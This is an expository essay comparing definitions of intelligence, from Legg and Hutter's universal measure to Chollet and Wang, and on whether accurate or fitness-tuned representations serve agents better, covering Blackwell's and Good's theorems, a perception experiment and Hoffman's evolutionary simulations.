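The Explorer has a far better model than the Fixed agent but scores lower. This result depends on the weights and the length of the game. If B were as simple as A, the Explorer would win by 0.200 to 0.188. It would also win if the game had a thousand rounds and each winning pull were worth 0.001, because two lost pulls would hardly matter.

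The Bayesian agent in the last row knows which two machines are possible and how likely each is. It pulls left in the first round, which pays on both machines. It pulls left again in the second because A is four times as likely as B, and if the lever fails, it knows that it is playing B. No agent can score higher. The Bayesian agent ends up with as good a model as the Explorer's but gives up less reward to get it, because the pull most likely to pay also reveals which machine it is playing. The Explorer lost because it gave up too much reward to learn this, and having the knowledge did not lower its score.

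### Adapting and learning

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Because such a system can't be sure that its beliefs are right and has no time to check them all, the definition requires it to keep adapting rather than to have accurate beliefs. A conventional program for sorting or arithmetic does not adapt, and Wang points out that most people would not call one intelligent.

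Taken literally, Wang's definition also excludes AIXI, which has unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter regard any mention of limited resources as superfluous if everything real has limited resources anyway, and wrong if not. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. But Wang wants a definition that will guide people who build AI systems, and those people have to work within limits.

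François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* summarises his view as emphasising generalisation and taking account of a system's prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. On Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, provided its designers did not build in more knowledge of the game. (His ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to test this kind of learning.) Accurate belief helps because a system that understands why a move works can use the idea in positions it has never seen.

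The Legg-Hutter formula also favours fast learners, since slow ones miss rewards while they learn. But unlike Chollet's definition, it gives full credit for skills an agent had from the start.

### Luck

Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem of luck with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by answering yes. By the thirteenth round, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern may say no and survive.

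They reply that an intelligent agent takes the actions we would expect to be most likely to succeed, even if those actions sometimes fail. The formula captures this by averaging over environments. If describing the gun takes ten extra bits, the deadly game has only 1/1,024 of the weight of the same game without the gun. Saying yes in the thirteenth round earns a twentieth of the total reward in the harmless game and loses at most the total reward in the deadly one. After weighting, the gain is about fifty times the largest possible loss.

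This deals with lucky outcomes but not lucky policies. The Fixed agent always pulled left, and left happened to be the right choice on the machine with more weight. Υ gives it full credit for this. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* objects that success-based accounts ignore the organisation behind a success, and the objection is fair in such cases. Judging whether an agent's policy is more than luck requires some idea of how the agent arrived at it.

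### Money and hardware

A rich agent can achieve more than a poor one. Intelligence Explosion's *playing taboo with intelligence* gives the example of a man given ten billion dollars by Bill Gates. He could then achieve goals in many more environments, but hardly anyone would say the money had made him more intelligent. The proposed solution is to divide an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses.

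Dividing success by resources also gives odd results. An agent that achieved a hundredth of what a person does with a thousandth of the resources would count as ten times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. We would not call the rat more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They prefer to treat efficiency as a separate quality.

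The money example doesn't require division. Under McCarthy's definition, a bank balance is not part of the computation. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, so its money belongs to the environment. A gift of money therefore doesn't change the agent. Faster computers are a harder case, because they may let an agent follow a better rule. Legg and Hutter would then call the agent more intelligent, which seems reasonable for a machine.

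### The giant lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. It could pass the Turing test, in which human judges try to tell a computer from a person by exchanging typed messages. No one could build it, because with a 30-character keyboard, a table of replies to every possible 20-character message would need about 3.5 × 10²⁹ entries. But Block was arguing about what is possible in principle, and a table seems to have no intelligence however well it performs.

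Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether an agent that does well in a huge range of environments uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Their formula covers infinitely many environments, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that those with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. A large enough finite table of AIXI's choices would therefore score nearly as well as AIXI.

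Their reply is consistent, but it isn't how people ordinarily use the word "intelligent". Someone who discovered that a witty correspondent was a lookup table would probably credit the wit to whoever compiled it. David Dowe, a computer scientist, suggested adding a requirement to the Turing test that the machine have a compressed representation of its subject, which would exclude the table.

This objection also applies to the accuracy view, since the table of sums in the previous section contained only correct answers. Supporters of either view must add a requirement about how a system works internally or accept that tables can be intelligent.

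### Which environments count

An agent's success also depends on the environments we test it in. If every possible environment counted equally, all agents might score the same, just as all search methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems (the "no free lunch" theorem). Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure because it gives simple environments more weight.

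The ranking of agents therefore depends on those weights, and the weights depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. An environment with a short description on one machine may need a long one on another. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

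Leike and Hutter later proved that a bad choice of reference machine can make an agent stick to any policy that a computer can follow, such as always pulling the left lever. Some reference machines give enormous weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. An agent that takes its initial credences from those weights will follow the policy to avoid losing all future reward. Experience can't correct this, because the environment looks normal for as long as the agent follows the policy.

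In one version of Leike and Hutter's construction, the agent's credence in the environment that punishes disobedience stays at about 99%, so if it expects a reward of 0.3 from obeying, it can expect at most 0.01 from anything else. With a suitable reference machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and an AIXI built for a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". Their machines are contrived, but there is no agreed way to decide which machines are natural.

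Pure prediction is less vulnerable to this problem. When Solomonoff induction predicts a computable sequence, changing the reference machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. A Weather Watcher that wrongly expects rain will see the dry day and can correct its credence, but an agent that never pulls the right lever doesn't find out what the lever does. This is an advantage of measuring intelligence by prediction. The constant may be large, though, so a forecaster with bad starting assumptions can still do poorly on a short sequence. Leike and Hutter say that extra exploration can reduce the problem for agents, so the Explorer got some protection in return for its two lost pulls.

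### What the goal is

Measuring success requires specifying a goal, and the choice of goal greatly affects the result. Legg and Hutter remark that if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) use reward to show the agent its goal. They explain that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, like the pain people feel when they touch something hot. An agent that fully controlled this interpretation could always give itself the maximum reward. They therefore think a separate goal system that the agent does not control would be most accurate, though for simplicity they make the goal system part of the environment.

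Outside a test, an observer has to infer the goal from behaviour. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), asked in a 2016 post about McCarthy's definition whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. Matuschak reports in *Rich Sutton* that Sutton, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, answered that a system has a goal when it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanism. A resident does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

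On this answer, whether something has goals, and so whether it can be intelligent, depends partly on the observer. This matters little for a person or a strong chess program, because almost everyone can predict them better by considering their goals than by studying their parts, but it matters more for simple devices. The accuracy view avoids this difficulty, but its supporters must decide which questions to ask.

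The Weather Watchers have no goals that they act on. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. They add elsewhere that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Their framework could include a Watcher if an examiner counted each forecast as an action and rewarded accuracy. The Watcher would then score well, but only because the examiner had given it a goal.

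### Prediction and steering

Several recent definitions combine accuracy with success. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), define intelligence by the work of prediction and steering. Under their definition, anything that does this work is an intelligence, whatever is inside it. Their companion page, *If Anyone Builds It*, compares this with defining an engine as anything that converts other kinds of energy into motion. That definition includes both a rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel, which have little else in common.

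Yudkowsky and Soares support this division of work with the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem. They state it roughly as follows: any entity that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or acts as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which describes how it trades off outcomes. The beliefs can be more or less accurate, but the utility function can be anything, as with the two opposing generals. They base their argument about the danger of AI on this possibility of having any goal.

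The theorem gives limited support to accuracy because it requires consistent preferences, and an agent can be consistent but badly mistaken. For example, someone who is certain that every coin will land heads can bet consistently with that belief. The theorem helps to explain why we should assess beliefs and aims separately, but we need another argument to show that good steering requires true beliefs.

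The definition also doesn't provide a single scale. The stock market is better at prediction and Stockfish at steering, but the definition doesn't determine which is more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares may not need such a ranking for their purposes, and they are happy for other people to define the word differently.

### Prediction and benefit

Chen wants a single definition of intelligence that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI systems. He reviews six candidates: scores on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. He then defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from those predictions, which he calls the *extended predictive hypothesis*. His term for the ability to benefit from predictions is *gainability*.

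The condition that the benefit comes from the predictions excludes the gambler who wins on a hunch. A Weather Watcher has only part of what Chen requires, because it can predict but gains nothing from its predictions. The same would be true of an agent that thrives on a useful distortion, because it gains without predicting accurately.

Under Chen's hypothesis, accuracy thus counts in its own right but is not enough. Using the hypothesis as a scale would require a way to compare a system that predicts better with one that benefits more. Without that comparison, the hypothesis has the same difficulty as prediction and steering.

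### Useful structure

Boris Djordjevic, who wrote *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, puts the emphasis on what a system has inside it. He defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness across a range of environments, all with limited resources. His measure of useful structure is

C = I(M; Z | H).

M is the system's internal state, Z stands for the future conditions that matter to its survival or goal, and H is what it has recently observed and done. The formula gives the number of bits of information that M provides about Z beyond what H provides.

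*Intelligence as Useful Structure* tests the idea on three simple agents. Each observes two random bits. The first bit determines the right action, and the second is irrelevant. A rule learner stores only the first bit, a lookup table stores both, and a third agent stores only the irrelevant one. In training, the rule learner and the table are always right, and the third agent is right half the time. Djordjevic then tried the agents in 1,000 environments with one to four irrelevant bits. The rule learner succeeded in all of them, the table in 54% and the third agent in none.

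C, the measure of useful structure, is one bit for both the rule learner and the table, so it doesn't distinguish them. They differ in their success in new environments, which is the kind of evidence Legg and Hutter would use. Djordjevic also rates the rule learner as 50% more efficient at acquiring its structure. That figure follows from his assumption that the rule learner erases two bits of memory in each training episode and the table erases three.

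His measure also bears on the dispute between accurate and useful representations. In the earlier example, an animal needs moderately salty water but can sort water into only two groups. If low, medium and high salt are equally common, the order-preserving sorting and the fitness-tuned one each give 0.92 bits of information about the salt level. But if all that matters is whether the water is good for the animal, the order-preserving sorting gives only 0.25 bits of information about that, while the fitness-tuned one gives the full 0.92.

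Djordjevic's measure therefore ranks the fitness-tuned representation well above the accurate one. For an animal with this single need, that seems right. But the ranking follows from his choice to count only information that matters to the animal's goal, so it isn't independent evidence that useful representations are more intelligent than accurate ones.

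## Why the more informative representation can do worse

The two ways of grouping salt levels carried the same amount of information about the world, but one was more useful to the animal. A representation can also carry more information than another and still be less useful. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues show this in their toy world, which has four equally likely states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The agent must name the first bit, and its payoff is the share of states in which it answers correctly.

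Representation A puts 00 and 01 in one group and 10 and 11 in the other. Knowing the group narrows four possibilities to two, which is one bit of information. The first bit is 0 throughout the first group and 1 throughout the second, so the agent always gets that bit right.

Representation B merges 00 with 10 and keeps 01 and 11 separate. Half the time the state is 01 or 11, and the agent identifies it exactly, gaining two bits of information. The other half of the time, the agent knows only that the state is 00 or 10, gaining one bit. The average is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 bits. But 00 and 10 need different answers, and the agent has to give the same answer to both. It is right in 01, in 11 and in one of the merged states, so it scores 3/4.

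| Representation | Groups | Information about the world | Best score on first bit | Best score on second bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {00, 01}, {10, 11} | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| B | {00, 10}, {01}, {11} | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% |
| C | {00, 01}, {10}, {11} | 1.5 bits | 100% | 75% |

Representation C carries as much information as B but always gives the first bit correctly. B does badly because only half a bit of its information is about the first bit.

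B gives the agent no false beliefs. In the merged group, the agent should have credence 1/2 in each state, because that is what its evidence supports. On the logarithmic score, B makes the agent more accurate than A does about which of the four states it is in, but less accurate about the first bit. Someone who measures intelligence by accuracy can therefore accept the example and say that A is more accurate on the question that matters here, so the example supports only the mild version of the objection.

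### How often less information wins

The preprint compares every pair of the 15 possible representations, assuming the agent always uses the best response rule for its representation. It scores each pair on three tasks (name the first bit, name the second bit, say whether the bits differ) and on the four possible averages of two or more tasks, which makes 735 comparisons. The more informative representation scores higher in 296 and the less informative one in 60. In another 211, the scores are equal but the amounts of information differ. In the remaining 168, the two representations are equally informative. The less informative representation therefore scores higher in about one in six of the comparisons where both score and amount of information differ.

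That share depends on how one counts. The preprint also counts each representation once for every combination of sensory filter and storage capacity that could produce it, and the less informative representation then does better about one time in eight. When the agent has to keep its old response rule after the representation changes, the more and less informative representations each do better 792 times. They tie exactly because the preprint lists every rule alongside its opposite, which turns each right answer into a wrong one and so reverses the result.

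None of these figures estimates how common such cases are among animals or machines. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and an AI tool helped write the code and text, although separate programs reproduced all the results. It is not presented as a test of the "fitness beats truth" theorem. A reader can verify the central example by hand.

### Adding distinctions

B adds a distinction that A lacks but no longer separates 00 from 10, whereas C keeps all of A's distinctions and adds one. An agent with C can treat 10 and 11 alike and behave exactly as it did with A, so its best score cannot fall. The preprint includes 135 comparisons in which one representation splits the groups of another without merging any. The finer one did better in 90 and equally well in the other 45.

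This is a simple case of a theorem that the mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. Suppose an agent receives one of two signals about the state of the world. The second signal is a *garbling* of the first if someone who had only the first could produce it by merging or randomly altering what they received. Blackwell showed that if the second signal is a garbling of the first, every agent can expect to do at least as well with the first, whatever its goals. Conversely, if every agent can expect to do at least as well with the first signal, the second must be a garbling of it.

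The theorem requires that the signals require no resources, that the payoff depend only on the state and the action, and that the agent choose the best response to each signal. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues illustrate the last condition with an agent that distinguishes all four states. If it has learned to name the first bit and keeps the same responses when the task changes, it does less well than it could on the other two tasks, even though its representation contains all the information it needs.

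Most pairs of signals are not garblings of each other, and Blackwell's theorem does not rank them. A is better than B for naming the first bit and worse for naming the second, so neither is better for every agent. Counting bits always produces a ranking, but agents with particular goals may have reason to reject it. (What happens when one representation has to serve several tasks is a later subject.)

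Where the merging happens also matters, because it can help before the noise enters but not after the message arrives. Suppose a lookout shouts "low", "middle" or "high" down a noisy pipe to tell a crew the water level. The crew always hear "low" and "high" correctly, but they hear "middle" as one of the other two words at random. If they only need to know whether the water is high, the lookout should shout "low" for the middle level too. If the three levels are equally common, the crew will then always be right, whereas with three words they would be wrong one time in six.

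In the pipe example, merging also increases the information that gets through, from 0.67 bits to 0.92. Rauh (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, gives a more surprising example, in which the unmerged channel carries more information however often each input occurs, yet the merged channel has a higher expected payoff for some decision. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) draws on such an example and looks for a narrower class of decisions for which ranking channels by usefulness would match Claude Shannon's ranking.

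### Free information

Blackwell's theorem compares two signals across all decisions. A related result, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, concerns one agent deciding whether to look before it acts. If looking doesn't itself reduce the payoff, the agent's expected payoff is at least as high when it looks first as when it acts at once, and it is higher if there is any chance that what the agent sees will change its decision. Skyrms writes in *The Value of Knowledge* that Leonard Savage had proved a form of this theorem in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version on two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

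Suppose Alice is deciding whether to take her umbrella on the Weather Watchers' planet. Out of every 100 days there, 30 are rainy and 70 are dry, and a ring around the moon appears before 24 of the rainy days and 14 of the dry ones. If she never looks at the moon, she should always leave the umbrella at home. She then loses 4 on each rainy day, or 120 over the hundred days. If she looks, she should take the umbrella only after a ring. She then loses 1 on each of the 24 rainy days that follow a ring, 2 on each of the 14 dry days when she carries the umbrella for nothing, and 4 on each of the 6 rainy days without a ring, for a total of 24 + 28 + 24 = 76. Looking reduces her average loss by 0.44 a day, although it makes her worse off on the 14 dry days that follow a ring.

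The proof is short. Write P(s, e) for the probability that the state is s and the agent observes e, and U(a, s) for the payoff of action a in state s. Then

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s).

The agent picks the best action separately for each observation on the left, and a single action for all of them on the right. An agent that sees the observation can still choose that single action every time, so the left side cannot be smaller. Graves showed in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that the result still holds when an observation makes something more probable but not certain.

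Skyrms points out that the proof assumes looking uses up nothing the agent values and changes neither the state of the world nor the available actions. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, after which it can't be used again. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. If a prisoner expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, he has good reason not to do the experiment.

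Whether the theorem holds also depends on which theory of rational choice is used. In Newcomb's problem, a tester who is usually right has predicted whether you will take only an opaque box or also a transparent one containing $1,000. She has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. *Evidential decision theory* judges an action partly by what it indicates about how things already are, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Skyrms points out that someone who follows this theory would refuse a free look inside that box, because whatever they saw, they would then take both boxes, and taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty.

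Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe a problem with inexact evidence. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer can reliably place it only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is "odd", and it favours the wrong answer at every other position too. If bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and pay $1, the observer would buy neither before looking and would certainly buy the losing one afterwards.

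The clock case depends on disputed assumptions, including that the observer cannot tell exactly what evidence they have received and considers the three positions equally likely. The problem cannot arise in the four-state world because its groups, unlike the clock's possible readings, do not overlap. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) find that Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose.

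Wheeler describes it as Bayesian lore that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. That fits the match, which Costello used up by testing it, but a hidden cost is hard to find in the clock. Explicit costs of learning matter much more to the dispute about intelligence than any of these puzzles, because every animal and computer incurs them.

### Paying for information

Good's theorem leaves out the money, time and opportunities lost in gathering evidence. If Alice loses 0.5 in sleep by going outside to look at the moon, she loses more than the 0.44 that looking saves her, so she does better to stay in bed with a less accurate credence about rain. Blackwell's result has the same limitation. A finer representation still allows choices at least as good as a coarser one does, but the improvement may be too small to justify storing and maintaining it.

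Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues add hypothetical prices to their model. If each bit costs λ, an agent's net performance is its payoff minus λ times the number of bits it retains. Applying this formula to the first-bit task gives:

| Representation | Bits | Net at λ = 0 | Net at λ = 0.2 | Net at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group for everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
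| B | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Every state separate | 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

When retaining information does not reduce the agent's payoff, A, C and the complete representation do equally well. If each bit retained reduces the payoff at all, A does best of the three, because only A leaves out everything the task does not need. If each bit reduces the payoff by more than 0.5, the agent loses more than it gains even with A, so it should perceive nothing and guess.

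The preprint's own example compares perceiving nothing with a representation that separates only state 11 from the rest. The second retains 0.81 bits and scores 3/4, so it beats perceiving nothing only when the penalty per bit is below about 0.308. At that penalty, however, A would be better than both. So a representation can beat a particular rival without being the best available. The preprint also applies separate penalties to sensory distinctions, storage capacity and the number of groups, and the break-even points differ. None of the penalties comes from measurements of real energy or computation.

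Costs give an agent a good reason to know less, but so far no reason to believe anything false. At a price of 0.2, the agent with A knows less than it could, but everything it believes is correct.

### Limited capacity

Many agents cannot increase their capacity in the short run, so they have to use what they have as well as possible. Shannon's *rate-distortion theory* describes this problem. The *rate* is the amount of information that gets through, and the *distortion* is the average harm from the resulting confusions. The theory describes how low the distortion can be at a given rate. *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2017) models organisms that face this trade-off. Perceptual machinery takes resources to build and run, but an organism that saves on it will confuse some states with others, and some of those confusions do serious harm.

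Which information an agent should keep then depends on how one measures distortion. Suppose an agent in the four-state world has room for only two groups. If its aim is to name the exact state and all mistakes count equally, all seven possible groupings are equally good, since each lets it be right in two of the four states. If the loss is instead the payoff it misses on the first-bit task, A is the only one of the seven with no loss.

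Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, analyze a case with continuously varying stimuli. An agent repeatedly chooses between two options and wants the one with the higher value of some quantity, such as brightness. It must divide a limited range of internal responses among the possible values. To make as few mistakes as possible, it should give each value a share proportional to its frequency f. If reward increases linearly with the value, the reward lost through a mistake is proportional to the difference between the two options' values. To lose as little reward as possible, the agent should then make the shares proportional to f^(2/3).

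The second rule moves some capacity from common values to rare ones. If one value is eight times as common as another, the first rule gives it eight times the share and the second gives it only four times. The agent makes slightly more mistakes overall but avoids some of the more serious ones.

Schaffner and colleagues first compared the two rules with old recordings from six cells in the blowfly's visual system. The second rule better matched the cells' responses to contrast, with no parameters fitted to the data. They call this evidence anecdotal, because nobody knows how contrast relates to reward for a blowfly.

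### The experiment on people

They then tested the idea on people in Zurich. On each trial, participants saw two striped patches for 0.6 seconds and said which was closer to diagonal. Nearly horizontal and nearly vertical stripes were about 3.4 times as common as diagonal ones, as in natural scenes. For these frequencies, the code that minimises mistakes gives the common orientations about 3.4 times as much of its capacity as the diagonals, while the code that maximises reward gives them about 2.2 times as much.

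The experimenters changed only how participants were paid. In the accuracy condition, a correct answer earned 15 Swiss francs and a wrong answer earned nothing. In the reward condition, pay depended on the chosen patch, from 1 franc for horizontal or vertical stripes to 46 for exactly diagonal ones, so choosing the wrong one of two patches with nearly equal pay cost little. Average pay was similar, with medians of 15.00 and 14.70 francs. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty for each person, which brought median accuracy to 77% in both conditions.

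The final sample was 86 people. In the first experiment, 25 people trained under both conditions on different days. In the second, 61 people each trained under one condition, with the patches in only two of four screen positions. The experimenters excluded another 26 people, 12 for moving their eyes too often, 11 because they could not do the task at its easiest level, and 3 for technical reasons.

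In the reward condition, people improved more on diagonal patches than on horizontal and vertical ones, and this difference was larger than in the accuracy condition (an interaction of 1.46 ± 0.65). Schaffner and colleagues then fitted a two-parameter model in which k measures overall sensitivity and q measures how strongly precision follows frequency. Ordinary practice would raise k, whereas a shift towards the reward-maximising code would lower q. During reward training, k hardly changed and q fell by 0.29 ± 0.15, ending 0.38 ± 0.14 lower than in the accuracy condition. The ideal q is 2 for accuracy and 4/3 for reward, so the difference was a little over half of what perfect adaptation would produce.

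A second task tested whether the change affected perception or only the choice between patches. Before and after training, participants saw a single patch and rotated another to match it. After reward training, their settings became more consistent for diagonal stripes and less consistent for horizontal and vertical ones, relative to accuracy training (−0.16 ± 0.09). In the second experiment, this happened only at the screen positions where they had trained (−0.12 ± 0.07), which suggests a change at an early stage of vision, where cells respond to particular positions. The evidence for a change in perception is moderate, because in both cases the model's estimated probability of no effect in the predicted direction was about 0.04.

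Artificial neural networks with limited capacity gave a similar result. Schaffner and colleagues trained a network for accuracy, froze its early layers and retrained the rest for reward. The retrained network lost more reward than one trained for reward from the start, and enlarging its later layers did not help. The gap disappeared once the early layers were free to change. Blackwell's theorem explains why, since the later layers cannot recover information that the early layers fail to pass on.

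The experiment supports the claim that payoffs affect which details people perceive precisely. It is weaker evidence about fitness, despite the paper's title, because participants earned money over a few sessions rather than reproducing over generations. Schaffner and colleagues also acknowledge that temporary attention could produce this effect without lasting changes in the brain. Their formulas cover only rewards that rise in a straight line, and their theory does not explain how people adapt.

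Both of the theory's codes are veridical in the structural sense, because they keep orientations in order, from horizontal or vertical to diagonal. They differ only in where they are most precise. So the participants did not come to see the world wrongly. They gave up some precision on common stripes to gain precision on stripes where mistakes mattered more, which is again the mild version of the objection.

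The strong version needs a payoff that favours breaking the order, as with the salt-seeking animal. Schaffner and colleagues simulated a similar case, with the highest reward in the middle of the range. Their agent estimated the stimulus, then calculated its distance from the ideal. It used its capacity best when it was less precise near the ideal, because options just above and just below the ideal are worth almost the same, so confusing them loses almost no reward. They present this as only one possible strategy. But it keeps the salt levels in order, which has an advantage over perceiving only "good" and "bad" because an animal in bad water also needs to know whether to look for more salt or less.

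## The evolutionary argument that fitness beats truth

Hoffman and his colleagues think that natural selection usually produces perceptions that show an animal what is good or bad for it but don't preserve the order of things in the world. If they are right, the strong version of the objection holds for nearly everything that people and other animals perceive.

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, in *The interface theory of perception*, begin with animals that make mistakes. Dragonflies have to lay their eggs in water, which they find by looking for horizontally polarised light. Oil slicks and shiny tombstones also reflect such light, sometimes more strongly than water, so dragonflies lay eggs there too. Male jewel beetles recognise females by their glossy, dimpled, brown wing cases. When people began throwing away beer bottles of the right colour and texture, the males swarmed over the bottles and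 ignored the females. Most vision scientists accept that insects rely on tricks like these but think that human vision is different, a distinction that Hoffman and his colleagues see no reason to make.

The animal examples give Hoffman's argument only limited support. Before there were tombstones, horizontally polarised light was good evidence of water, so a dragonfly with the same eyes and reasonable credences would have gone to the same places. To show that selection favours distortion, Hoffman needs cases in which a distorted perception does better than an accurate one in the environment where it evolved.

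### Icons on a desktop

The *interface theory of perception* compares what we see to a computer desktop. A text file may appear as a blue rectangle in the corner, although the file itself is not blue, rectangular or in a corner. The icon lets the user move or delete the file while hiding the circuits and voltages involved. According to the theory, space and time are our desktop and physical objects are its icons.

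An obvious objection to Hoffman's view is that he wouldn't pick up a rattlesnake. He agrees that he wouldn't, for the same reason that he wouldn't carelessly drag the icon of an important file to the bin. He argues that taking our perceptions seriously doesn't require taking them literally. This is a fair answer, since a snake bite shows only that seeing a snake is a reliable sign of danger.

*Objects of consciousness*, a paper by Hoffman and Prakash, includes an objection about a charging tiger. The objector says that truth serves fitness in that situation, and asks why we don't have kaleidoscopes for eyes if perception isn't about truth. The kaleidoscope question is easy to answer within the theory, because a kaleidoscope's patterns do not vary with what is good or bad for the viewer. Hoffman can accept that truth sometimes helps, as with the tiger, because he needs to show only that the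 perceptions that best serve fitness are often inaccurate.

Hoffman and his colleagues admit that the desktop comparison has a weakness, because folder icons do faithfully show how the folders are nested. They therefore base their argument on definitions. A *naive realist* perceives the whole world with all its structure. A *critical realist* may perceive much less, and in its own terms, such as colours, but its perceptions preserve structures such as order. This is what "veridical" has meant so far. A *strict interface* strategy does not preserve those structures and keeps only a systematic relation between the probabilities of perceptions and the probabilities of events in the world.

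### The 2010 simulations

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, made such strategies compete in computer models. In the simplest game, two agents take turns choosing among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. A "truth" agent sees the exact amounts. A "simple" agent sees green if the amount is above some boundary and red otherwise, and takes a green territory when it can. Agents that collect more food leave more descendants. Seeing more takes time, so a simple agent chooses before a truth agent. It also takes energy, so each agent loses energy according to how much information it uses, which is 3 bits for simple and about 20 for truth.

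The simple strategy does best with a boundary at about 58 units. When it chooses first, it can expect 69.7 units of food, compared with 50.5 for an agent choosing blindly and 75.5 for one that sees everything and also chooses first. One bit per territory therefore gives the simple strategy over three quarters of the benefit of perfect sight.

By Mark and colleagues' formulas, the simple strategy with this boundary would drive the truth strategy to extinction even if information were free. Against a simple opponent, simple earns 59.1 and truth earns 55.1. Against a truth opponent, simple earns 69.7 and truth earns 63.0. Simple wins because it chooses first, so the game mainly shows that speed can matter more than detail. It doesn't show that distorted perception beats accurate perception, because simple's two colours keep the amounts of food in order.

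Mark and colleagues recognised this and designed a second game to test distortion. The payoff now follows a bell curve that peaks at 50 units, as it might for salt. Truth still sees exact amounts and knows what each is worth. The other two agents see only three colours. The critical realist's colours cover low, middle and high amounts in order. The interface agent sees one colour for amounts near the peak, a second for amounts somewhat above or below it, and a third for both extremes. These are the average payoffs against an interface opponent:

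| Agent | Information free | Truth pays 10% of its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 64.46 | 58.01 |
| Interface | 61.77 | 61.38 |
| Critical realist | 59.05 | 58.66 |

The agents finish in the same order against the other two opponents. When gathering information doesn't reduce payoffs, the truth agent drives both rivals to extinction. The interface agent takes over once gathering information reduces the truth agent's expected payoff by more than about 4.3%. This threshold falls to 2.8% in a game with 30 territories, and to 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory, because the truth agent has much more to look at.

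Truth loses in this game only because of the penalty on the information it uses, and most of that penalty is for memory. Truth is penalized for about 20 bits of perception and for storing a separate payoff for each of the 100 possible amounts, which adds the equivalent of another 66 bits. An agent that saw exact amounts but remembered only the peak and width of the bell-shaped payoff curve would avoid nearly all of the storage penalty. If working out payoffs from the curve carried no penalty, this agent could compete with the interface agent at about five times the penalty per bit.

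The comparison between the interface agent and the critical realist is better evidence for Hoffman. Both have the same deductions and the same number of colours, yet the interface agent, which breaks the order, earns 2.7 units more because distortion is useful with so few colours.

The size of the interface agent's advantage depends on the limit of three colours. The interface agent divides the scale into five stretches and reuses two of its colours. A critical realist with five colours could give each stretch its own colour, make all the same choices and also preserve the order of the stretches. The formula that Mark and colleagues use would deduct about 0.2 units for the extra colours at the higher rate in the table. Selection in a very large population could still eliminate the realist over that small difference. But if the realist had any other use for knowing whether there was too little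 or too much, it would come out ahead once that knowledge gained it more than about 0.2 units.

### What the simulations support

Mark and colleagues wrote that natural selection *can* drive truth to extinction, not that it always does, and asked for further simulations with finite populations, learning and less tidy perceptions. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues originally set out to reproduce some of the early simulations but could not find a single software package that would let them do so exactly.

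Hoffman and colleagues later make a stronger claim, that realists have a chance against interface strategies only when payoff always rises or always falls as the amount of the resource increases. The table above contradicts this, since the payoff there rises and then falls, and truth still wins when gathering information reduces fitness only slightly. The claim is more plausible for agents with very few categories.

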